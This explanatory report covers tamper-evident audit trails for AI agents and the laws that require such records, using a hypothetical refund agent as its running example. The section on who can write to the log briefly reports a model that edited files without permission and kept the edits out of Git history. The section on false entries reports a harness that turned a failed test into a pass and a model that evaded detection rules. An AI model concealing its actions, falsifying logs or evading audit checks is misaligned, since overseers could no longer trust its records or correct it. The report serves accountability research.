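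Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions or a whole system when nobody can check each decision properly. The refund agent could have a named senior owner who answers for the gold-customer note even though no person approved it. That owner would need the authority to restrict the agent's memory or shut it down, because otherwise they would be blamed for problems they had no power to stop.

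## Whether the record is complete, unaltered and lawful to keep

Suppose the shop blames its employee for the €90 refund, and the employee replies that somebody removed a manager's approval from the audit trail. Because the shop runs the database that holds the trail, nobody can tell from the trail alone whether the employee is right.

To settle the dispute, the record needs four properties, and different techniques secure them:

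| Property | How it could fail at the shop | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| True when written | The agent logs "store policy" as the source of a customer's claim | A second record of the same event, written by someone else |
| Complete | The trail never received the manager's approval | A second record, compared with the first in both directions |
| Unaltered | Someone changes €90 to €40 on Thursday | A hash chain or Merkle tree, with the latest hash held outside the shop |
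| Open to the right people | Every employee can read customers' messages, or the investigator can't | Access controls, and encryption with separate keys |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a financial auditing standard distinguishes "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) from "completeness" (the record includes every event). Vendors of tamper-evident logs mostly offer a third property, evidence of any later changes to the record.

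### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the new content and the previous entry's hash:

hashᵢ = H(hashᵢ₋₁, contentᵢ)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256 for H. The toy version here multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in euros and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
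| 1 | €20 | 0 × 7 + 20 = 20 | 020 |
| 2 | €90 | 20 × 7 + 90 = 230 | 230 |
| 3 | €35 | 230 × 7 + 35 = 1,645 | 645 |

If someone changes the €90 to €40, the second calculation gives 180, which doesn't match the stored 230. They could replace 230 with 180, but then the third entry should have the hash 295 instead of 645. They would have to recalculate every hash from the edit onwards. (The toy function is far too weak for real use, because a refund of €1,090 would produce the same 230 as a refund of €90.)

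Anyone who can write to the file can easily recalculate the hashes. If the editor replaces 645 with 295, the chain is consistent again and the edit is invisible. The only remaining evidence would be a copy of the number 645 held by someone the editor cannot influence.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor may have to recompute a long stretch of it. A Merkle tree makes this quicker by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root:

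```
              root = H(A, B)
             /              \
     A = H(h1, h2)      B = H(h3, h4)
       /      \            /      \
     h1       h2         h3       h4
```

To prove that the second entry is in the tree, the shop gives the auditor that entry, h1 and B. The auditor hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1 to get A, combines A with B, and compares the result with the root. The auditor doesn't have to see anyone else's refund. For a tree with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes like h1 and B, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. According to *Right to History* (2026), earlier research showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' security certificates, uses the same structure. A second kind of proof shows that entries have only been added to a log since an earlier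 root.

The auditor still has to know that the root is the original. The shop could rebuild the tree after an edit, just as it could recalculate a chain, so an outside party needs to receive the root before any dispute begins. Under one proposed internet standard, *draft-maintainer-1f916-agent-record-01*, an independent witness checks that each new root is consistent with the last, signs it and publishes the signature where the log's operator cannot change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also notes that others still have to trust an operator that runs its own append-only log.

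*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these layers one at a time by tampering with a log of 10,000 invented agent events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees exposed those too. Neither layer caught a fork, in which the operator keeps two histories and shows one to the auditor and the other to the customer. Each history is consistent by itself, so only a comparison with externally published roots revealed the fork.

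Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many parties copy. They estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If an agent produces one event a second, up to 100 seconds of recent history has no outside copy. A blockchain is most useful when the parties haven't agreed on a witness. The team accepts that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one, but didn't test its system against either.

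### False and missing entries

A hash chain does not detect entries that were false when they were written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a chain to the log of a coding agent's harness and made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

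Such gaps also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found calls missing from the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model, although every log looked complete and orderly.

Zhao proves that no check of the log alone can establish that it is complete. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised refund and doesn't log it. The log, including every signature and hash, is then identical to what it would have been without the refund, so any check must give the same result in both cases. Sending the latest hash to a witness doesn't help, because the witness receives the same hash either way.

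Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked people and models whether each log was genuine. The model that was best at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the genuine ones as altered. People, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

A second record of the same events, made by a recorder outside the agent's control, does help. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and every process and file change on the machine. They then compared this ledger with the agent's log to find events missing from the log and invented events that appeared only there. With rules fixed before the test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

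The team also tested a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass, both in its log and in its messages to the model. The record of messages contained the false result, but the operating system had recorded the failure, which exposed all 11 cases. In another experiment, a model that knew the rules got past them 35 times by reusing genuine sentences from the log. A one-line fix stopped all 50 of its next attempts. These tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method could be harder to apply to agents that run for days.

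The payment company keeps its own list of refunds, so the refund shop already has a separate record to compare with the agent's log. If that list contains four refunds and the log only three, the log is probably missing one, but the shop would still have to find out who made the fourth. Zhao gives a similar invented example in which a signed log contains three emails and the mail server's list contains four. Zhao leaves open who sent the fourth, because a person might have used the agent's account.

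The payment company cannot confirm who raised the limit or what the agent saved to memory. The shop would need other outside records for those, such as logs from the companies that host its prompts and memory.

Disproving a claim is also easier than proving it. Suppose the shop says that a manager approved every refund above €50. One such refund without an approval disproves this, provided the list of approvals is complete. To prove the claim, the shop has to match every such refund to an approval and show that no refunds are missing from its records. Zhao recommends specifying the rule, the period, the records and who writes them before anyone looks at the evidence. That would stop the shop from redefining "approved" after finding the €90 refund, but Zhao has not tested the method in a real audit.

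### Who can write to the store

An agent or employee who can change the prompt should not be able to change the record of those changes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) reports that a model found a way to edit files without permission and then kept those edits out of the Git change history.

The log should be on a separate system where the agent can add entries but cannot edit or delete old ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's machine holds no keys and a separate service writes every decision to a hash chain. Dai and colleagues gave their two recorders separate database accounts and blocked every network route except the one through the recorder. No outside connection succeeded in 84 runs.

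Keeping the log on a separate system protects old entries better than new ones. An attacker who takes over the machine where events originate can't change entries already sent to the other system, but can send it false ones from then on. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise only to preserve the history from before a break-in. An administrator of the system that holds the log could rewrite the whole log, and only a copy of the latest hash kept outside that system would reveal this.

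Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to read the source code, and a model from another company gave the same verdict for 15 of the 16 frameworks.

### Current designs

| Design | What it can show | Overhead | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MutMem | An authorised account changed a memory's priority, and nobody altered that record later | Median of 4.9 milliseconds and 966 bytes per change | 20 timed changes on one machine, plus deliberate tampering |
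| halo-record | Nobody edited or reordered the entries; with a witness, nobody removed entries it had already counted | Documentation gives no figures | A built-in demonstration and early users |
| Agent Flight Recorder | The same, plus forks, and one entry can be checked without showing the others | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 and 272 for a plain log | Invented events; speed also measured on 38 real ones |
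| Dai and colleagues' ledger | The agent's log omits or invents messages | At least 1.08 times the size of the logs; 2.78 times as stored | Five harnesses and 14 short tasks |

None of these delays would matter to an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer. The omissions in each design are a harder problem.

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) presents a memory system that never deletes an entry in normal use. Instead, it raises or lowers a number that controls how readily the agent retrieves the entry. A signature on each change covers the old number, the new number and the memory concerned, and links the change to the previous one. In tests, the system rejected direct edits and signatures copied from other memories, and its verifier detected altered values and signatures. The system cannot detect a malicious change signed with a stolen key. Saidi both built and tested the system, so an independent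 trial would be useful.

A valid signature is not evidence that a passage is true. In another test of MutMem, Saidi planted 500 misleading passages, and the system accepted and retained all of them with valid signatures. A separate detector then labelled them as probable attacks, which kept them out of the results given to the agent. But Saidi had tuned the detector on the same material, so it may do worse on new attacks.

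Halo-record is an open-source package that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals to a hash chain. Anyone can verify the chain without a password or the vendor's help. Its author, Brian Kuan, writes in the documentation that an operator can still "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", so he recommends a witness that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash.

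The documentation calls the witness's result a "completeness verdict", which is too strong. If the witness counted 500 entries on Tuesday and the file has 480 on Wednesday, someone removed at least 20. But the count can't reveal a refund the agent never recorded. Kuan told Help Net Security that adoption is early and that most users are engineers and security researchers trying it out (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*).

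Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that special hardware could later prove that every action passed through an unmodified recorder. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but an attacker might still find a way around it or steal the hardware's key.

### Personal data in a permanent log

A complete record of Wednesday's refund contains the customer's messages, order and account details. A copy of the agent's memory may also contain other customers' details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations, such as when a company no longer needs it. This right has exceptions, including for legal claims, and other laws may require a company to keep some logs for a minimum period.

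MutMem can delete data only by wiping the entire memory, so a shop could not erase one customer's data without losing everyone's. The problem is milder with an ordinary hash chain. The shop can blank a customer's message inside an entry, but the entry then no longer matches its hash, and an auditor cannot tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says a company still has to meet its duties even if its technology makes deletion impossible. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) advise keeping the data off the blockchain and using the chain only to prove that the data existed. The guidelines mainly concern shared blockchains, but the EDPB suggests the same measures may help with a chain that one company runs for itself.

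The shop could follow this advice by storing customers' messages in a separate database and putting only their hashes in the chain. It could then delete a message without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* goes one step further and adds an entry for the deletion itself, so an auditor can see that someone removed the content on purpose. What an investigator can still find out depends on how the shop removes it:

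| Method | What is left | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction that keeps who and when | The account or session, the time and the kind of change | The wording; and, if the hash goes too, any way to authenticate a copy found elsewhere |
| Destroying the encryption key | Unreadable content, its hash and the surrounding entries | The wording, in every copy encrypted with that key, including backups |
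| Storing only hashes from the start | A hash and basic details such as the time | The wording, unless somebody else kept it |

#### Redaction

Redaction is the easiest of the three to understand and to explain to a customer. Suppose the shop redacts the gold-customer note in one of Anthropic's memory stores, which also blanks the note's hash. If the customer later produces a screenshot of the conversation, the record would still show that a session saved something at 16:00 on Tuesday, but the shop could not use the record to confirm what the note said. The names and times that remain may also be personal data, particularly the employee's name.

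#### Destroying a key

Destroying an encryption key, as LinEra does for memories, makes data unreadable even in copies that the shop would struggle to find one by one. The EDPB warns that encrypted personal data is still personal data. Without the key, it stays unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption. If the key has already leaked, destroying it does not make the data unintelligible.

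The way a system creates its keys also matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute a key for each event from a key for its batch, and compute the batch key from a master secret:

batch key = F(master secret, batch number)

event key = F(batch key, event number)

In an audit, this lets the shop give an investigator the keys to three events without exposing the other 97 in a batch of 100. But deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can recompute the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key, which would make the other 99 events unreadable unless the shop first re-encrypted them. Their formula also lets anyone with the master secret recreate the batch key, so the shop would have to deal with the master secret too. A separate random key for each customer would make erasure simpler.

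#### Storing only hashes

A company that never stores the text has less to leak or erase. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that replaces sensitive values with hashes, so the company can reveal a value later and verify it against its hash. An investigator can confirm a value that someone supplies but cannot search the log for an unknown rule or rerun the agent with its original input.

A plain hash can also reveal the original data if there are few possible values. A refund of up to €100 has only 10,000 possible values in cents, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. The usual defence is a salt, a long random value hashed together with the data. If the shop deletes both the data and the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the customer. The EDPB still treats hashes as personal data and considers unsalted ones generally inadequate for personal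 data on a public blockchain.

Halo-record's documentation says that personal data stays out of its records "by construction", but this contradicts the EDPB's position. The package hashes the values and adds a summary, from which it removes secrets and personal data that match common formats. It would probably catch an email address, but could easily miss a sentence about a customer's illness.

Whether any of these methods legally counts as erasure depends on what other information could identify the person. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying a key meets the legal standard. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the final guidelines for not clarifying when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. The EDPB accepts that, after successful erasure, an entry may have "lost all its semantics" and serve only to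 verify neighbouring entries.

### Short retention and zero-retention contracts

Anthropic may delete memory versions after 30 days, even if no one has asked for their erasure. The shop can keep a longer history by exporting them, but it then has to search the export too when a customer asks for erasure, because redacting a version at Anthropic does not change the exported copy.

Under a zero-retention contract, a model provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. This protects customers if someone later breaks into the provider's systems, but it also removes a separate record that outsiders could use to check an agent operator's ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every one matched their own ledger exactly. The operator could not have altered those copies. Without them, an outsider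 would have only the operator's word that its ledger was genuine.

A provider could reduce this loss by returning a signed, salted hash of each request and answer, then deleting its own copy of the text. The shop would keep the text, the salt and the signature, and could later prove that it had not changed the exchange. The shop could still hide an entire exchange by deleting all three, unless the provider also kept a count of the calls.

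For the disputed refund, the shop should keep the relevant messages until it has finished its reruns and any legal claim is over, and let only the people handling the case see them. After that, it may not need the customer's messages. The sentence "Gold customers need no receipt" doesn't identify anyone by itself, so the shop could probably keep that sentence, the time and the change history, and erase the conversation the sentence came from. The shop would still know which rule led to the payment, but could no longer check whether the agent had understood the customer.

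## What laws and official proposals require to be recorded

In December 2026, no AI law required the shop to keep a record of the manager's approval, the new refund limit or the note about gold customers. Such a requirement would have made the dispute over the approval easier to settle. The law could require these kinds of records if the same agent sorted job applications, edited a drug maker's production records or worked for a government agency.

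A rule may require a record of what a system did, how it changed, or who approved the change. The new AI laws deal mainly with the first two, while the clearest rules on approval are older and come from drug regulation and government computer security. Some of these texts are binding law, and others are guidance that companies may ignore, although following it is often the easiest way to show they have met a legal duty.

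### Who the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of these systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, none of which resembles handling refunds.

The duties fall on providers and deployers, as defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent on a rented model for its own use is therefore both a provider and a deployer.

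The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, rules for listed uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

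No company yet has to keep the records the Act requires for high-risk systems. Under Article 111, a private company's system that is already in use when the rules start will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. To rely on this exemption, a company may need a version history to show that the design has not changed significantly.

### Logs of what a high-risk system did

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that could make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification, the Act's term for certain unplanned changes after release. They must also support monitoring by the provider after release and by the deployer during use.

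Article 12 specifies what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article does not require any log to name the people who changed a system.

A provider might therefore log every request, tool call and answer but leave out the system prompt, and argue that it had complied. A regulator could object that such a log would not help anyone notice a substantial modification made through the prompt, and would have the better argument because the article explicitly mentions substantial modifications. The provider could easily avoid the dispute by adding a configuration fingerprint to every log entry and keeping the text that each fingerprint identifies.

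aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects Article 12 to tools that machine-learning teams already use. It suggests a log of each time the model runs, versions of the data with unique identifiers, and a run number that allows a team to reconstruct how it produced a model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs with model versions and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated a task or who was supposed to check it. That is a good reason to log handovers and reviews, but the article's wording does not clearly require it.

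Providers must keep these logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a company that leaves all its logging to a supplier may have little to show an investigator. Flux Point Studios, which sells record-keeping technology and so has an interest in the matter, reasonably warns that a system often outlasts the contract with the supplier that keeps its logs. The six-month minimum is much longer than Anthropic's 30-day period for memory versions.

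### Documentation of how the system changed

Providers must also write technical documentation before releasing a high-risk system and keep it up to date, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation to include the system's version, "reflecting its relation to previous versions", and the versions of relevant software. It must also describe relevant changes the provider made during the system's lifecycle, a requirement Mishcon de Reya also reproduces.

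This record of changes can contain much less than a version history. The sentence "In March 2028 we raised the limit from €50 to €100" describes a change without preserving either prompt, so nobody could use it to rerun the old agent. The annex also doesn't define "relevant". Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a separate section on tracking changes in its guide to this documentation, but the guide isn't binding.

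The Act deals with approval only indirectly. Annex IV requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 17 requires a quality management system with procedures for handling modifications and a description of managers' and other staff's responsibilities. A provider could satisfy both with a good written procedure and signed tests, without naming the person who approved a particular prompt. If an outside assessment body approved a change, Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documents. But providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, so there will often be no such approval.

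Article 18 requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years after release. For a system released in January 2028, the provider would have to keep the description of a change made that March until 2038, but the logs of what the agent did in March could be gone by October 2028. An investigator who arrived after that would know that the limit had risen but might find no record of the decisions the agent made under it.

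The July amendments simplify the documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

The Act's definition of a substantial modification combines several conditions:

```
substantial modification =
    the change comes after release
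    AND the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it
    AND ( it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements
          OR it changes the intended purpose )
```

A conformity assessment is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same company keeps using it. Under the European Commission's product-safety guide, which uses a similar concept, a provider does not have to repeat tests on parts the change did not affect.

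Changing a prompt can meet this definition. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests a list of changes that could affect compliance, including new tools, different safety filters, revised arrangements for human oversight, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. The list is a proposal for official guidelines, which were still in preparation in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, and companies like these have an interest in which changes meet the definition.

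One of CERRE's examples resembles the shop's prompt change. A retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, then uses the vendor's settings page to alter the scoring weights and lower the score needed for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data. CERRE does not say whether this is a substantial modification, because that depends on what the vendor's original assessment covered.

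The retailer needs to know the answer because, under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. If the vendor had replaced the underlying model in the same month, each company might blame the other for a shift in the rankings. A record of who changed what would determine which of them had to give the regulator the documentation.

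The definition works less well when several systems depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second system sets off alarms sooner for patients whom the first has rated as high-risk. The first system's vendor then releases an update, which is probably not a substantial modification because it was planned in advance. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the second system's version history would show no change.

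### Changes approved in advance

Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an official explanation of the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed the change at that time.

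Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, because a broad plan takes more work at first but avoids the need for new assessments later. CERRE points out that performance must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. To show that it has, a provider needs to know how the system performed at the start and how it performs now.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. A law from 2022 allows manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in an application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

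| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer expects to make |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with the scores that the new version must reach |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination |

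The law permits these plans, while most of the detail comes from the guidance.

One hypothetical example in the guidance concerns software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. If the new version does so and still detects real emergencies as well as before, the manufacturer can document the tests and release it. If the software then turns out to also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this new use without applying to the FDA again, because the plan covered only reducing false alarms.

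The impact assessment is useful because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as the shop's did. A similar plan for the refund agent might allow any limit from €50 to €150, as long as the receipt rule stayed in place and the agent made no wrong payments on 500 old requests. Version 8 would fit this plan, but the note about gold customers would not, because it removed the receipt rule.

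Advance approval also changes what an audit trail has to contain. Someone making a planned change no longer needs separate permission, but has to record which part of the plan covers the change and whether the tests passed. Without that record, an investigator would know only that the company had permission to make some changes.

### Incident reports and rules for the largest developers

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrong refund of €90 is far below this threshold. Because the duty covers only high-risk systems, it will have little practical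 effect before December 2027.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident, but the provider must not, before informing the authorities, alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting a false memory entry could break this rule if the deletion also destroyed the entry's history. Saving a copy of the whole configuration first would be a sensible precaution.

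Companies that build the largest models have had their own duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission can now enforce those rules. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release. They also agree to add a dated changelog whenever they update their safety framework, explaining how and why it changed.

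The code also requires developers of the riskiest models to allocate responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. These roles establish who is responsible for a type of risk, but a developer could fill all four without recording who approved a particular edit to a system prompt. Following the code gives a company less legal protection than following an official EU standard, because only a standard creates a presumption that the company complies.

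California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose ones) to publish a safety framework. Within 30 days of making a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification. They may redact trade secrets and other sensitive details but must keep the full text for five years. This creates a good record of changes to the company's safety policy, but the requirement does not cover its products' prompts and settings.

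SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of critical incident is an unauthorised change to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt did not change the weights and caused no known injury, so xAI probably would not have to report a similar edit under this law.

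New York's RAISE Act will apply to large frontier developers from 1 January 2027. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An outside auditor could ask for internal change records that the public never sees. None of the three laws applies to a company that only rents a model.

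### Older rules on who altered a record

The FDA's 1997 regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, covers electronic records that other FDA rules require companies to keep, such as the production record for a batch of medicine. The system must automatically keep an audit trail with the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes such a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", so the old value must remain readable. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself.

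Part 11 requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. Signatures like these would have shown who at the shop wrote version 8 and whether anyone approved it.

Part 11 may cover an agent's prompt, even though the prompt is not a batch record. The regulation requires an audit trail of changes to "systems documentation", meaning the documents that govern how staff operate and maintain the system. A drug company could reasonably treat a prompt that tells an agent how to edit batch records as part of that documentation, although the regulation predates such agents. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing some of Part 11, including the audit-trail requirement, so enforcement may be less strict than the regulation's wording.

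The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a similar rule for stockbrokers. Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep many of their business records, including communications with customers, for three or six years. For decades, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they have been able to keep an audit trail instead, which must show every modification and deletion, when it was made and, "if applicable", who was responsible. Brokers that choose this option must also be able to recreate the original record.

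That option fits agents fairly well, because software can keep editing a record as long as the old versions are preserved. But the rule does not require anyone to approve an edit. It also refers to an individual, so when an agent makes the change, a firm might decide that no individual's name applies. The rule covers specified business records, so it would apply to an edit to an agent's prompt only if the prompt itself counted as one of them.

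### An unfinished logging standard

Article 12 leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* summarises its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. An information model specifies what data each log entry holds and how entries relate, which should make logs from different companies easier to compare.

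In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while a companion European standard, EN 18229-1, was still at the stage where national bodies comment and vote. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users. The draft also covers how a company should use risk management to decide which events to log.

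Neither standard was final in June. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a projected publication date of the end of May 2027, and its *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives mid-June for the European edition of the international standard. If those dates hold, companies will have about six months to adapt before the high-risk rules start. According to the European Parliament, only one of the Act's harmonised standards had been published by October 2026. It covers quality management, including procedures for handling modifications, so companies have an official standard for managing changes but not yet one for logging.

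### Guidance on configuration and agents

The most direct rule on approving changes comes from NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Its control on configuration changes, CM-3, sets out a process that a company could apply to a prompt almost word for word:

1. Decide which types of change need control.
2. Review each proposed change, and approve or reject it with its effect on security and privacy in mind.
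3. Record the decision.
4. Make the approved changes, and keep records of them for a chosen period.
5. Monitor and review the whole process.

US federal agencies must apply this control to systems whose failure would cause moderate or serious harm. It is guidance for everyone else. Another control in the same catalogue requires agencies to keep earlier configurations so they can roll back.

The first step matters most for an agent, because an organisation that lists software updates and security settings, but not prompts or memory, could follow the other steps perfectly and still miss both of the shop's changes. In 2025 NIST proposed versions of its controls adapted to AI, including for single agents and for groups of agents. In early 2026 it published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, asking how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. So far these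 proposals and questions impose no duties.

In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It recommends limiting what an agent can do, naming the people responsible, requiring human approval at important points and monitoring the agent after release. Because it is written for agents, it addresses matters that the older rules leave out, such as which tools an agent may use. But its approval points mainly concern what an agent is about to do, so a company could require a person to approve every large refund and still let the agent rewrite its own notes about who qualifies.

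### The rules compared

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the system did | How it changed | Who approved the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, in automatic logs | Yes, as a description of relevant changes | Only in part, through signed tests and any outside body's approval |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to meet duties already in force | Serious incidents | Yes, for model documentation and safety frameworks | Names roles, not the approver of each change |
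| 21 CFR Part 11 | Law in force | Actions on covered records | Yes, with the old values | Yes, where other FDA rules require a signature |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Law in force | Covered business records | Yes, if the firm chooses the audit-trail option | No, but it may identify who made the change |
| FDA change control plans | Law permits them; guidance gives the details | Test results | Yes | Yes, the FDA authorises the plan in advance |
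| California SB 53 | Law in force | Critical safety incidents | Yes, for the safety framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Law, applicable from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Mainly through published frameworks | Not for each change; Illinois adds outside audits from 2028 |
| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-3 | Binding on many federal systems, guidance for others | Covered by other controls | Yes, for the types of change on the organisation's list | Yes |
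| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | Yes, through monitoring | No detailed requirement | Approval mainly of the agent's actions |

### What the shop would have had to record

Ordinary bookkeeping rules would require the shop to record the €90 payment, but none of the rules in the table applies to its agent. The agent isn't high-risk, the shop doesn't develop frontier models, and refund notes aren't medical or brokerage records. The shop could still be obliged to keep an audit trail if it promised one in a contract.

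But if the agent also decided which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use would be high-risk, and from December 2027 the shop would have to keep logs and documentation as the system's provider. Suppose version 7 let the agent grant up to €50 of credit without asking an employee, and version 8 raised this to €100. Employees would no longer decide on credit between those amounts. Human oversight is one of the high-risk requirements, so the change would almost certainly count as relevant, and the shop's documentation would have to describe it. The change might also be a substantial modification, unless the original assessment had already allowed for a limit of €100.

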